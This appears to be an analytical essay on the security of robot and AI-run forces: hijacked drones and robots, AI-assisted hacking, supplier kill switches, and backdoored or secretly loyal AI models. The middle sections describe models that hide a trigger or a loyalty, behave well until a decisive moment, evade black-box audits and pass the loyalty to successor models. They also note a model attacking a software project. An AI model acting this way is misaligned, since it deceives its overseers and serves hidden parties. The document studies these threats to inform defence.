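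Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Pentagon lawyer, doubted the engineer's story. But he added that drones had seemed so powerful partly because the United States had not used them against enemies who were good at hacking (Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*). The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted the American story, because the aircraft did not seem to have crashed and its fail-safes should have brought it home (Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*).

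The engineer's account explains more of the evidence, including the damage to the drone's underside, which he blamed on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two landing sites. But the account comes from one anonymous man whose government gained prestige from it, so the case is weak evidence that anyone can steer a military drone at will.

If he was telling the truth, Iran did not need the drone's command codes. The drone did what its designers had programmed it to do, but in the wrong place. A human pilot would probably have looked out of the window and noticed that it was the wrong airfield. Either way, the Americans lost the aircraft, and Iranian engineers could take it apart.

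### Robots that strangers could take over

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let a stranger within wireless range take complete control of robots from the Chinese company Unitree. It affected two models of robot dog and two of humanoid. A captured robot could then capture other Unitree robots nearby without further human help, and Makris warned that an attacker might gain "an army of robots". Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected dogs. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn the force and that it ignored him (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025). Unitree had stopped answering the researchers in July, but announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes.

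A company's lack of interest in security does not seem to be the whole explanation. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, called the security design of one of these robots, the G1 humanoid, the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. But they also found that the robot sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. A survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), found stark differences in security between makers of four-legged robots.

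In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more ways to take over a version of the G1. He tested robot-to-robot spread on only two machines in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree has reportedly fixed these flaws as well.

Unitree's robots are commercial products, which may be less secure than a weapon built for an army. But armed forces use the Vision 60, a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics. Spain's cybersecurity agency warned that an intruder on the robot's local network could steer it or lock out its operator. The agency said nobody had reported a solution (Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026)).

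A flaw that let each captured robot capture others would be especially dangerous in the square, where 1,000 identical robots would stand close together. If each captured robot captured one more every minute, the intruder would control all of them in about ten minutes. A mutiny can stall when it reaches soldiers who won't join until many others have, but robots that share the flaw would all be equally easy to capture.

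### Klincewicz's argument

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015), the philosopher Michał Klincewicz turned worries like these into a general argument against autonomous weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers because they do not panic, take revenge or act outside the chain of command. Klincewicz replied that this benefit comes with a larger danger.

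His argument has three premises:

1. An autonomous weapon that follows the laws of war needs very complex software.
2. Complex software is insecure.
3. The harm from hacked weapons outweighs the gain from soldiers who always obey.

He concludes that nobody should deploy such weapons.

For the first premise he borrows a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of each action before it moves. When the bomb goes off, that robot is still proving that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing them when its bomb explodes. Philosophers call the difficulty of telling what is relevant the *frame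 problem*. Klincewicz expected any solution to require an enormous program, with separate search methods for hostage rescues, forests and every other setting.

Klincewicz explicitly left machine learning aside, and engineers have since found that language models can usually pick out what matters without a separate search method for each setting. But this replaces one kind of complexity with another, because large models are hard to inspect. The robot dog at Black Hat suggests that an outsider can exploit what a model has learned without finding a mistake in its code. So the premise holds for robots that must use judgement in a crowd, though it is weaker for a drone that only has to follow a truck.

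### Whether software can be secure

Klincewicz supports the second premise with research linking a program's complexity to the number of its bugs, some of which let an intruder in. He also says that any computer system can be broken into. The Unitree flaw only partly supports his argument, because it was in the feature that connects the robot to a wireless network, which has nothing to do with ethics or relevance. A much less intelligent robot with the same feature would have been just as easy to capture.

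One reply to him is software verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In a programme called HACMS, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had researchers rebuild parts of an unmanned helicopter's software this way. It then gave professional hackers access to one part of the aircraft's computer, but they could not get from there to the flight controls.

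This answers the claim that nothing can be made secure, at least for the most important parts of a machine. A verified core could stop a robot from firing without a valid order, whatever happened to the rest of its software. But engineers can prove only what they can specify. They can prove that a robot accepts orders only with the right code, but they can't prove that it recognises an armed protester, because they have no precise definition of one. The tools that check software can also have faults. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic reported in December 2026 that its Claude models had found more than 100 errors in a part of the Linux operating system that decides whether small programs are safe to run.

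The other obvious reply is to isolate the weapons. Klincewicz admits that a weapon with no outside communications would be very hard to hijack, but he thinks it would be useful only in predictable places, such as open desert or sea, because nobody could give it new orders. A ruler who had sent 1,000 such robots into the square could not call them back if the crowd began to leave peacefully.

The ruler could instead put the robots on a private network cut off from the internet. This is worth doing, but it puts most of the protection at the edge of the network. In Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, the security researcher Matt Brown says that designers of private camera networks often assume no intruder will get in, so they leave the cameras without passwords. He suspects that Tehran's cameras were on such a network, though nobody has confirmed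 it. One disloyal insider can also open a sealed network, so the ruler still depends on his technicians. The Irish Times reported that after Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of the camera system that protects Vladimir Putin while engineers tried to seal it off.

### How bad a hijacking would be

The third premise is the weakest. Klincewicz says in a footnote that he assumes hacked weapons would do significantly more harm than disobedient soldiers, and he acknowledges that this assumption needs a more rigorous defence. He also writes as if hacking were certain, but the comparison depends on how likely hacking is.

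Suppose a human army has a 5 percent chance of defecting when the ruler needs it. Suppose also that a hijacking of a robot army would be four times as bad for him as a defection, because the robots would attack him, while defecting soldiers would just go home. If the robots never defect, he does better with them as long as the chance of hijacking is below 1.25 percent. If a hijacking would be 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25 percent. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for any real force, but the chance of hijacking would vary a lot between a country that checks its robots carefully and one that buys the cheapest.

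Klincewicz also counted harm to everyone, including civilians whom angry soldiers might kill. The ruler weighs the risks differently, because he counts a soldier's refusal to fire as a loss. A ruler who fears mutiny above all might therefore accept a risk of hijacking that would be indefensible from the public's point of view.

### Hacking compared with bribery

Bribing or recruiting members of a force is the human counterpart of hacking. For example, Israeli prosecutors say that Iran has paid Israeli citizens to map a leading politician's jogging route. The two methods differ in cost, how easily the controller can detect them, and whether he can undo the damage.

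The cost of bribery rises with each soldier bribed, whereas a hacker pays mainly to find a way in. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $20,000 to turn one soldier and $5 million to find and use a flaw that works on every robot. Hacking is then cheaper against any force of more than 250, and the saving grows with the size of the force. Real operations can be expensive, though. Israel reportedly spent $300 million over several years to booby-trap thousands of pagers and radios used by the Lebanese group Hezbollah. That is $60,000 each if there were 5,000 of them, although Israel tampered with these devices before delivery. A briber also may not need to pay every soldier, since one colonel can bring a battalion along.

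The more soldiers someone tries to bribe, the more likely the plot is to be detected, because any of them may report it. If each soldier has only a 1 percent chance of doing so, a briber who approaches 100 soldiers has about a 37 percent chance of staying secret. With 1,000 soldiers, the chance is about one in 23,000. Robots don't report hacking attempts unless someone has built in a way to detect them. An intruder who only reads their data does nothing the ruler can see. One who gives them commands is exposed at once, but by then it may be too late to respond.

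Detecting a breach also doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Iranian politicians knew about the cameras months before Khamenei died. In July 2026 the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabat reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had admitted that the intelligence breach behind the killing was still open.

Machines are easier to restore to service than people once somebody finds the problem and can fix it. Engineers can wipe a robot, correct the flaw and send it back to work the next day, whereas few commanders would trust a guard again after he had taken foreign money. A spy service may therefore prefer a recruited colonel to a hacked robot, because a routine update could end its control of the robot. But an intruder with full control may be able to block updates, as Makris warned about Unitree's robots. Repairs also can't undo what an enemy has already learned from a camera,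 a captured drone or an officer who talked.

### Whether AI favours the attacker

All these costs may change as AI gets better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, which later attacked a real software project. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software weaknesses without human guidance, and UK AISI found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

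The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This is worse for defenders than the reverse would have been, because defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers must also exploit them.

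A simple model shows that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how reliably defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose a robot's software contains 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find half of them, independently. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker has about 25 usable flaws left. If better AI lets both sides find 90 percent, the attacker has about nine. But if the defender fixes just half of what it finds, the same improvement in AI raises the attacker's total from about 37 to about 50.

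So better AI helps defenders if they fix flaws promptly, and otherwise helps attackers. Robots have a poor record on fixes. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a database launched in December 2026 lists 255 publicly known flaws specific to robots and has confirmed evidence of a fix for about half, compared with 90 percent for AI software. Some of the other flaws may have fixes that the database doesn't record. But even nine usable flaws could be too many, since an attacker may need only one.

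Searching for flaws first helps the defender, particularly if both sides use similar models and so tend to find the same ones. This is the argument for Glasswing. But the head start was short. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

A head start also helps some governments more than others. A government on good terms with a leading AI company could have the company search its robots' software for flaws before anyone attacked it, though it would then have to trust the company with that software. Iran could not easily do the same. Sanctions make it hard for it to buy up-to-date equipment, and pirated copies of Windows are common there, as Kang and Mednick note. A ruler in that position may have good reason to fear his soldiers, but his enemies would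 probably find his robots easier to hack than those of a richer and better-connected state.

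## Backdoors and secret loyalties

Security that keeps intruders out of the ruler's robots doesn't help if someone altered them before he bought them. Suppose the robots have cleared the square six times without fault. The seventh time, a man in the crowd unfolds a yellow banner with a certain pattern, and all 1,000 robots stop. They have a *backdoor* that the banner triggers.

Now suppose the robots serve for years without anyone unfolding a banner. Throughout that time, the software that plans their patrols plays down warnings about an ambitious general and keeps units away from his barracks. When he marches on the palace, the robots let him through. They have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of someone other than their apparent controller.

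### A fixed act or a hidden purpose

Whoever plants a backdoor chooses the signal and the machine's response in advance, whereas a secret loyalty specifies only a goal, such as helping a general. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the model then has to work out what would help him in each situation and whether it could act unnoticed. The model can therefore help the general in situations he never foresaw, but only if it is capable of such reasoning.

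Some cases fall between a backdoor and a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places hidden behaviours on two scales, how many situations trigger the behaviour and how freely the model chooses what to do. For example, a password might switch on an otherwise dormant broad loyalty.

A secret loyalty differs from a singular loyalty, which is open. If a president demands robots that obey only him, parliament and the press can object. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret loyalty escapes this scrutiny, so people need technical means of finding it.

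*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with government AI, adds a simpler category, ideological bias. For instance, planning software might rate one party's marches as more dangerous than everyone else's. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying kind of tampering because the bias is always active, so testers can find it by having the software rate enough marches. People may still disagree about what a neutral rating would be.

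Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay dormant throughout testing. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that fights normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield, and then fails to attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that tampered targeting software could pass its tests and later direct strikes at allied forces.

Banerjee and Aarne rank secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat, but in June 2026 they judged that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on anyone's behalf. A month later, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project. The model was only pursuing its assigned task, but the attack suggests that some of the necessary abilities already exist.

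Real cases so far are minor. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, which let users bypass the model's restrictions. That July, people found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and attributed the behaviour to the model's information about who had made it. Perhaps nobody planned it, but users were getting answers shaped by one man's opinions without being told.

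### Who could plant one, and when

Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest danger. They have wide power over how their companies develop models, and if AI systems replace the engineers, few people will be left to notice what the leaders do. Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely attackers, since they have money, skilled hackers and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They consider company insiders moderately likely attackers, because insiders have access but risk prison. A foreign intelligence service can also recruit an insider.

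The two rankings are compatible. Foreign states may try more often, while a chief executive who tried would probably succeed more easily, especially in the future Forethought describes, when AI does most of the development work. Officials could also plant a loyalty. Where parliament is the lawful controller, the president who orders the robots might have the most to gain from their secret loyalty.

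An attacker could tamper with a model at several stages of its development. Early training uses enormous amounts of public text. Outsiders can contaminate this text, but they cannot be sure that their material will get past the company's filters or have the effect they want. Later training mostly uses private data, so tampering with it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than the public text. An attacker could also replace the finished model with an altered one.

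The ruler's own inspectors see the robots only after all this has happened. Forethought therefore warns that even intensive vetting at purchase may come too late. Each later update from the supplier also needs a new inspection.

### How a loyalty could reach later models

AI companies already use models to write code and produce training data, and many want AI to take over AI research too. A secretly loyal model doing this work could give its successor the same loyalty, and that successor could pass it on again. Eventually a defence contractor might put one of the descendants into the ruler's robots, years after a person last tampered with a model. Forethought expects passing on a loyalty to be much easier than planting the original, because models that might have caught the tampering would be helping with it.

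This is a forecast, and it depends on AI doing much of the research with little human supervision. Although a model can favour a general in many small ways, it can influence its successors only through their training data, their design or the stored models themselves, which limits the plotter's options. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* recommends that companies guard all three closely.

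*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on defending against such plots, adds that a plotter who used an AI to do the research would have to instruct it in fairly plain language. A company that kept and read those messages might catch the plot at the start. But the plotter might be the chief executive, and the AI systems that check the messages might have been altered too. British intelligence had a similar problem with Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who for a time ran its anti-Soviet section.

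### Moles and models

A mole like Philby is the closest human counterpart to a secretly loyal model. A foreign service has to recruit moles one at a time, and any of them may lose their nerve and confess. Catching a mole can even be useful. During the Second World War, Britain made captured German spies send false reports home.

A foreign service could make all of a ruler's 1,000 robots disloyal in one successful operation by altering the model that runs them. If it recruited ten of his 1,000 human soldiers, he would still have the other 990. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) warns that AI inside government agencies can pose the same danger as a disloyal employee, and that the agencies' programmes for catching insiders have not yet adapted to this.

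On the other hand, investigators can copy a model, test it millions of times and examine its internal workings.

Even a large number of random tests can still miss the signal that triggers a backdoor. If the pattern on the yellow banner would turn up by chance in one test in a billion, a million random tests have only about one chance in 1,000 of including it. Testers do better if they deliberately try likely signals. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for trying out detection methods. Ranking candidate signals by their effect identified the right one wherever the backdoor worked, while three more elaborate methods never did. The ranking method can only find the right signal if it is among the candidates.

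An inspector who can look inside the model may not need to guess the exact signal. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) made the signal stand out in all eight backdoored models tested. In one, the signal was a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary talk about Harry Potter also stood out. An inspector who tried a plain yellow banner might therefore get a hint that something was wrong.

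These successes are with backdoors. A secret loyalty may have no fixed signal to find, but it does have a beneficiary. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 people and governments deserve priority as suspects, or up to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. The ruler could write his own list, with the general, his brother and the supplier's chief executive near the top. His inspectors could then test the robots in situations where obeying orders would hurt the general, and compare their behavior when the same orders would hurt another officer.

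Each such comparison takes much more work than showing the robots a banner. A secretly loyal model might also behave well if it recognised the test. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a model trained to favour one politician was hard to detect by questioning it from outside, but that checking its training data worked better.

A ruler who catches one human mole learns little about how many others there are. If he finds that one robot's model is secretly loyal to someone else, he knows that every robot running a copy of it is too, and he can withdraw them all. But he then has no force until someone supplies a clean model.

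### What each defence can prove

Banerjee and Aarne propose four lines of defence and consider all of them underdeveloped.

*Infrastructure security* protects the computers, data and models that a developer works with, for example by requiring several people to approve any change. It also lets the ruler check a model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the numbers in the model. If someone alters even one number, the code changes. A matching fingerprint is very good evidence that the robots are running the model his inspectors approved, but that model could still have a backdoor or secret loyalty. Fingerprints are less useful during training, when the numbers are supposed to change.

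*Data auditing* means recording where training data came from and filtering out suspicious data. Finding poisoned data gives auditors strong evidence of an attack and may help them trace it, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the data is clean. Training data can run to trillions of words and word fragments, so even a filter that catches 99.9 percent of the poison may let through enough for an attack to work. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which an AI checker failed to remove poisoned examples even with full details of how the attack worked.

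*Model auditing* covers the outside questioning and internal inspection already described. It can prove that a backdoor exists, because inspectors who suspect the yellow banner can unfold one and see whether the robots stop. A clean result doesn't rule out a backdoor, since it shows only that these methods found nothing. The results also depend heavily on how much access auditors have to the model. Forethought cites an experiment in which teams that could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, and a team limited to outside questioning did not. A supplier may refuse that access to protect its trade secrets, or may have much better AI than the inspectors.

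*AI control* assumes that the model running the robots may be disloyal. The ruler gives it narrow tasks, monitors what it does and isolates it from systems it doesn't need. These measures can limit the harm the robots do, but they don't show whom the robots serve. For example, robots that physically can't leave a city square can't help a disloyal general at the palace. Monitoring alone may be too slow to stop armed robots before they shoot.

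The ruler could also buy from several suppliers and have their models check one another. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 5 percent chance of selling him altered robots. The chance that at least one does so is about 14 percent, so he is more likely to own some disloyal robots than with one supplier. But the chance that two or more do so is below 1 percent, and even then they might serve different people. This protection disappears if all three suppliers built their robots with the help of the same altered model, which Forethought thinks could happen if one AI company gets far ahead of the rest.

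### The effect of doubt

After using every defence, the ruler might still think there was a 2 percent chance that his robots secretly served the general. Years of good service would hardly lower that estimate, because robots waiting for the general's signal would patrol just as well as loyal ones. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a secretly loyal AI would probably behave well for a long time and act only once it could make a decisive difference.

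On an ordinary patrol, the ruler could accept a 2 percent risk that his robots secretly obey the general. The risk is much higher if the general marches on the palace, just when the ruler needs the robots, because the general is more likely to march if they obey him. Suppose he would certainly march if they did, and would have only a 5 percent chance of marching if they did not. Once he marches, the chance that the robots obey him rises from 2 percent to about 29 percent.

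Even if the general planted nothing, he could exploit this doubt by spreading a rumour that he had. Unfounded suspicion has damaged human organisations too. In the 1960s James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, became convinced that the agency had a Soviet mole. He never found one, but his hunt ruined several officers' careers and badly disrupted the CIA's work against the Soviet Union.

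A ruler who took the rumour seriously might order the robots to stay in their depots during a coup they would have defeated. He might also plan ahead and use robots in the square but human guards at the palace. He would then have to pay and watch those guards, and he could not be sure they would fight for him either.

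## Suppliers who can switch a system off

A supplier has power over the ruler's robots if they need its help to keep working, even if it has hidden nothing in them. A *kill switch* is any means of disabling equipment from a distance, including withholding a service the equipment needs.

### What a machine needs after delivery

Suppose the ruler bought his 1,000 robots abroad. They communicate with headquarters through the supplier's satellites, and a model in the supplier's data centre interprets his orders. If the supplier closes his account, he loses the whole force within a minute. The supplier's technicians could also disable the robots through the remote access they use for repairs.

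Other kinds of dependence on the supplier take longer to hurt the ruler. The robots recognise weapons and vehicles using data that the supplier keeps current, so without new data they gradually get worse at recognising newer ones. Without software updates, any flaws that hackers later find stay unfixed. The robots also wear out. Suppose the ruler starts with 1,000 working robots, 5 percent of those still working break down each month, and only the supplier makes the parts to repair them. With no spare parts, he has about 735 working robots after six months and fewer than 600 after ten. A stock of 200 parts would give him about four more months, and his mechanics could gain a little time by taking parts from broken robots.

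### Starlink over Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to communicate with its front-line units and fly many of its drones. Since 2022, the service has been cut for Ukraine, then cut for Russia, and then slowed for Ukraine.

In late September 2022, as Ukraine was retaking land in the south, Musk ordered an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included Kherson, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (2025). Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Drones watching Russian troops lost their connection, and artillery crews struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said the blackout stopped his side from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town. The three people believed Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke a nuclear attack. SpaceX called the report inaccurate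 but didn't identify an error. Musk had promised in March 2025 that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals" (quoted in Zadorozhnyy, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*).

The soldiers who lost their signal could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or someone's decision to cut it off. A ruler whose robots stopped working would likewise not know whether to repair them, look for saboteurs or negotiate with a foreign government.

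In February 2026 SpaceX used its power to help Ukraine. Russian troops had been using Starlink terminals imported through third countries, and by the end of 2025 they were mounting them on attack drones. Ukraine drew up a whitelist of approved terminals, and SpaceX disabled the rest (Kolomychenko 2026, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*). Terminals also shut down if they moved faster than 90 kilometres per hour, which made them useless on most attack drones.

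An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that Russian units had "lost all control", according to IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience but no collapse of command, because Russian troops still had radios and fibre-optic cables. The Starlink block probably affected drones most. The Institute for the Study of War judged that it was already making it harder for Russia to strike Ukrainian supply lines. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not registered their terminals in time.

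Ukraine's own drones had been exempt from the speed limit because they had access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink. But on 14 October their connections began to drop above 160 kilometres per hour, and the next day above 60 to 80, before the limit rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions. Full speeds did not return until 24 October (Associated Press' *Ukraine’s Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (2026)).

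Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior American official said the president had made no such request. Musk said the U.S. government controls Starshield and decides on any limits. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate, calling the issue a contractual matter (ABC News, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*, 2026). On 20 November, a leading Democrat in Congress was still threatening to withhold SpaceX's funding until someone disclosed who was responsible (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk's SpaceX without answers*, 2026).

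Washington was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. If the limits were part of that pressure, they show that a supplier can make a service a little worse each day until the customer changes the orders it gives, without switching the service off.

A supplier may be able to limit how a ruler uses his force without switching anything off. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, said his defence ministry had sought American approval to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. A ruler who must ask before giving certain orders shares control of his force with the supplier, however well the machines obey him.

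### The F-35 without a kill switch

In early 2025 the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers then asked whether it could also disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies, and Canada and several European countries began to reconsider buying the jet, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The Pentagon's F-35 office said "There is no kill switch" in a statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025). Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that one existed. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block its jets from outside and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence. Nobody has produced evidence against these denials.

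They also leave most of the problem unsolved, as TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues. Many of the F-35's electronic components come in sealed boxes that the jet's owner may not open, so they must go back to approved facilities for repair. ALIS, a computer network that ODIN is replacing, manages spare parts, and crews use it to load mission data before each flight. These data describe enemy air defences and help the jet find the route on which radar is least likely to detect it. American facilities process the data under American rules. Britain asked for its own laboratory to do this work, and the United States refused in 2009.

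An air force that lost this support could still fly for a while, but its jets would be easier to find and shoot down, and fewer would take off each month. It would also start with few fully ready jets to spare. The fleet's full mission capable rate, the share of jets ready for every kind of mission, fell to 25 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026), even though nobody was withholding support. The Swiss statement is therefore believable for a flight tonight, but much less so for a year-long war.

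In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and withheld jets and parts that Turkey had paid for. Israel is the only customer to have negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs imported parts. A favoured ally could get such terms, but a ruler whom the supplier distrusts, and who needs them more, probably could not.

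### Crypto AG

A supplier sometimes gains more by keeping equipment running than by switching it off. From the 1950s into this century, more than 120 governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. Greg Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), a Washington Post investigation based partly on an internal CIA history, revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to the others. The rigged machines' encryption looked sound to customers, but American and German codebreakers could break it.

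During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States exploited Argentina's reliance on these machines to gather intelligence, which it passed to Britain. Argentina became suspicious afterwards, so the company sent an expert to Buenos Aires. The expert blamed an older device and said the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

Like the cameras in Tehran, Crypto AG's machines performed all the tasks their owners gave them. If a ruler's supplier can read what his robots send to headquarters, it may keep them running for years only because the intelligence is useful. Buying from a neutral country would not necessarily protect him, since Crypto AG's customers had bought their machines from Switzerland.

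### A force that runs on a rented model

With AI, suppliers can also withhold access to the model itself. Most customers of the leading AI companies don't have their own copy. They send requests over the internet to the company's data centres and get answers back.

On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as part of a licensing system that exists in practice, although the president's executive order on AI disclaims one. Someone who rents a model therefore depends on the goodwill of both the company and the government that can give the company orders.

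Suppose the ruler's robots had been using one of those models. Each robot's own software would still have kept it upright and away from walls, but nothing would have turned "clear the square" into tasks for 1,000 machines. He could presumably have switched to an older model, but his engineers would have had to find out quickly what it would refuse to do and how it would treat a man who sat down on the pavement. Without a replacement, he would have needed the 110 commanders and squad leaders again, whom he might have dismissed years before.

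The models were gone for 19 days, or about 5 percent of a year. The ruler's risk of losing his force on a day he needs it is higher than that, because suppliers and their governments don't pick days at random. Washington is most likely to cut him off when he does something it dislikes, which could well include sending armed robots against a crowd.

How a customer gets the model matters as much as who makes it. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it could not switch off a model already running on the department's own systems. But a supplier can cut off a customer who reaches the model over the internet.

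### Foreign advisers and trainers

Rulers have long relied on foreigners to run their human armies too. British officers led Transjordan's army, the Arab Legion, and Britain paid for it. During the war of 1948, Britain ordered its serving officers there to leave the fighting, which immediately weakened the Legion. But when King Hussein dismissed its British commander, John Glubb, in 1956, Jordanian officers were able to take over because they had spent years learning the work. A ruler who rents an AI model keeps none of its skill if the supplier withdraws it.

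In other ways, soldiers cope worse than machines when a supplier withdraws. The U.S. Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, in *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), identified the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the single most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse in August 2021. The withdrawal took away the contractors who had maintained the Afghan air force's aircraft. It also destroyed morale, because soldiers who expect their government to fall have less reason to fight for it. Robots that can still work without their supplier carry on regardless of who seems likely to win.

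### Remedies and their prices

The most complete remedy is to make everything at home, but it is usually the slowest and most expensive. Russia is building Rassvet, its own rival to Starlink, and Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian companies involved in it (Katola, 2026, *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*). Earlier Russian efforts went badly. Kolomychenko notes that Gonets, a satellite system in development since the 1990s, can carry only short text messages, and that a digital command network still did not fully work after hundreds of billions of roubles had been spent on it. European governments are also hurrying to build their own military satellites after American restrictions on satellite data (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Europe’s push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market*). Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the British think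 tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

A domestic company can still threaten to stop service. During a quarrel with President Trump in 2025, Musk said that SpaceX would decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He took it back, but only after NASA's lawyers had begun to ask whether his words counted as ending the contract. A ruler can send the police to a domestic company, unlike a foreign one, but arresting its chief executive might not restore the service the same day.

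He could instead buy from several suppliers. When Reuters asked Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, about Starlink, he said, "In wartime, you want redundancy." Poland pays for several satellite systems at once, but the alternatives may be much smaller. In mid-2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites, and OneWeb, its most advanced rival in low orbit, had about 650. Ukraine began looking seriously for substitutes after the October limits, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), but an army can't replace tens of thousands of terminals in a week.

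The benefit of a second supplier also depends on where the suppliers are based. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 percent chance of cutting the ruler off in a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance of losing both is one in 400. If both are American and the US government decides for both, the chance is still about 5 percent, and paying for the second supplier has gained the ruler very little.

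The ruler can ask to run the AI model on his own computers, which is called local hosting. A foreign government can then block future versions but not the one he has. He would have to pay for a data centre, chips that may be subject to export controls, and maintenance staff. He would also need a company willing to hand over its most valuable product, and few would give it to a ruler they did not trust.

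An *open-weight* model avoids this last difficulty, because its developer publishes the numbers that make it up and anyone can download them. Once the ruler has a copy, nobody can take it back. But open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI found a wider gap in hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

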